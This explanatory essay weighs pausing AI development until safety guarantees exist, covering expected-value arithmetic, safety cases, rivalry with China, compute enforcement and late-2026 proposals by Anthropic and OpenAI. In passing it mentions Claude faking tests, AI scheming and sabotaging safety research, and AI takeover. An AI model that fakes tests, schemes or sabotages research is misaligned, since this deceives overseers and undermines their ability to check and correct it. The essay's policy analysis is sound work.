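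Whether researchers can produce a guarantee depends on what it has to cover. They could probably prove that the software around an AI blocks unapproved connections, but that would be a poor reason to end a pause, because the AI could still give harmful advice. A proof that an AI will never cause a catastrophe, even indirectly, would be a good reason, but it requires a model of people and institutions that nobody knows how to build. The impossibility theorems don't settle whether a guarantee is possible, because a developer needs to prove only one system safe, not every safe system.

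The case for waiting depends heavily on whether and how soon a guarantee arrives. Suppose each of the next 100 years is worth 1 unit without advanced AI and 2 with it, and a catastrophe would reduce the value of all those years to zero. If going ahead now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.9 × 200 = 180. A pause that ends after T years with a perfect guarantee is worth T + 2(100 − T) = 200 − T, so waiting is better if the guarantee arrives in less than 20 years. If it never arrives, the pause is worth only 100, and going ahead is better if the risk is below 50%.

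Now suppose that a guarantee will take ten years if it is possible at all. The pause is then worth 190 if a guarantee is possible and 100 if it isn't, so people would have to be about 89% sure that it is possible before choosing to wait. If they agree in advance to go ahead after ten years with or without a guarantee, the pause is worth 172 even if a guarantee is impossible (10 for the years of waiting plus 0.9 × 180 = 162 for the other 90 years). People would then need to be only about 44% sure.

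Counting 1,000 years instead of 100 would justify a much longer wait, but going ahead would still be better than a permanent pause if the risk were below 50%. That threshold depends on how much AI would improve life, and it would fall to about 9% if AI made life only 10% better.

PauseAI accepts that its pause might be permanent. It writes in its proposal that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and that if it is, nobody should ever train such systems. This position is consistent for anyone who thinks the risk is high enough, or that developers have no right to impose it on everyone else.

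Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a pause would last an extremely long time, because people won't forget about a technology that could help them so much. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. Her argument works if the pause is a law that a later government can repeal. But a political decision would then end the pause, and people might make that decision because they were tired of waiting rather than because a guarantee existed.

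### Whether companies could make even a safety case

A safety case can use any kind of evidence, so it should be easier to produce than a proof. But Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who complained about Claude's faked tests, argued in early 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce good enough safety cases if AI advances quickly. He meant thorough arguments that a company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime is below about 0.25%. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing such a safety case if they build AI that outperforms top experts within four years.

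One obstacle is that a company would have to protect its model weights from theft by the world's most capable governments, even when those governments try their hardest. He thought no company was likely to achieve this in time without crippling its own work.

Another is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that all the evidence about scheming would look favourable. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at around 3%, which would have to fall twelvefold to reach 0.25%. Safeguards that work even against a scheming AI might provide some of that reduction, but he thought there was about a 40% chance that they couldn't achieve a tenfold reduction at a reasonable cost.

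AI could speed up this work. He estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, it would add about six years' worth of research before the most dangerous systems arrived. But most of that research would come from AI systems powerful enough that they would need a safety case themselves, since they could sabotage the research if they were scheming.

These numbers are one researcher's judgements, but they are also a reason to doubt that there will be a formal guarantee in the same period. A proof with well-supported assumptions would make a strong safety case, so a company that can't make a strong safety case doesn't have such a proof.

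Greenblatt also doubted that a company would stop if it failed, because the pause would take years and end its position as a leading developer. He didn't think a relatively careful company should stop alone, because it could use its own AI to reduce the danger from less careful companies.

### Rivals that keep going

The most common objection to a pause by one company or country is that competitive pressure discourages each from slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes this pressure as intense. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Companies also have little commercial reason to wait for guarantees, since customers already buy AI without them.

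Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A country that waited ten years for a guarantee would lose that lead long before the wait ended.

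In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This supports some slowing, but it doesn't show that Chinese progress would stop.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop capability research and resume it if others don't follow. The company would move its staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them, so a failed attempt would do it less harm. But if a rival refused to pause, the company could resume before anyone had a guarantee.

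The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours stopping AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that if China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would favour resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race. It wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, a demanding standard that does not require mathematical proof. International agreement on any version of a pause is hard to get, and the Safeguarded AI programme had already become less hopeful of agreement on gatekeepers.

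### Stockpiled chips and lost benefits

If chipmakers keep working during a pause, companies could restart with far more computing power than they had before it. If the supply doubled every year, a five-year pause would end with 32 times as much. The next models might be several generations ahead of the last, and nobody would have learned from the versions in between. A government could prevent such a jump by raising the permitted computing power in small steps, or by restricting chip production during the pause.

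wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite. On this view, rapid progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, and a pause would probably end it and cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding. The two fears partly cancel out, because companies are unlikely to stockpile chips if their investors have left. Which one is more realistic depends on whether investors expect the pause to end, and a condition that nobody knows how to meet would give them little reason to.

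The same post argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Amodei also stresses the benefits people would lose, especially in medicine. Suppose AI could prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of the world's total. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, about 80 million of the people now alive, which would justify a delay of up to about 13 years. Counting future generations would justify a longer delay, though they would also lose the benefits if the pause never ended.

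Labs can also reduce risk without a pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower, without delaying any new capability. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance of catastrophe by at most about one more percentage point.

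But Gan's model sets a deadline for each new capability, so it doesn't test a pause of many years. A 14% chance of catastrophe is also far higher than supporters of guarantees would accept.

### Enforcing a pause

Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Governments could then limit the share used for capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up something more lasting.

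A long pause is harder to enforce than a short one because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous model fell by two thirds each year, after five years it would be 1/243 of the original amount. Inspectors would then have to watch many more computers, unless governments also restricted research into more efficient training methods.

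On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Such an order would not apply to Chinese developers.

### Better AI makes proofs cheaper

A pause could also delay the guarantees required to end it. If companies had stopped scaling at GPT-4 in 2023 to wait for guarantees, they wouldn't have built the models that now write proofs about software libraries.

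Supporters of a pause can reply that researchers would keep existing models, which can already write millions of lines of proof. Governments could also exempt AI trained only to prove theorems, although ARIA's experience suggests that general-purpose models may overtake specialised ones.

The objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, because the harder work is now writing specifications and world models, which depends partly on human decisions and experiments. It still applies if building a good enough world model requires AI well beyond today's, because researchers would then need the dangerous system to prove that it was safe.

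### The announcements of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic itself decides when it has met this higher standard.

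In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates how much these waits would delay two milestones if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress:

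| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results aren't independent confirmation. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time.

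Amodei wants laws under which companies assess the risks of each new frontier model, government agencies or licensed organisations test it, and outside evaluators work inside the companies. Governments could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The evidence would come from tests, audits and expert judgement, and would not have to include a proof. Lifland supports these measures but expects disputes over which risks are unacceptable, and prefers limits on computing power to rules that depend on safety cases.

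OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could pass each limit only by "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes the requirement as "proof of safeguards", but OpenAI doesn't ask for a mathematical proof. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

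David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposing that developers stay below a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. OpenAI suggests measuring models' progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

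Manheim points out that perplexity per token isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a probability of 1 in 256. The model that splits it into four tokens has a perplexity of 4, and the one that splits it into eight has a perplexity of 2, although they predict the sentence equally well.

A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that this model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities suggest. They still consider the limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least involves a number.

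Two months earlier, OpenAI had set out its own plans in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.
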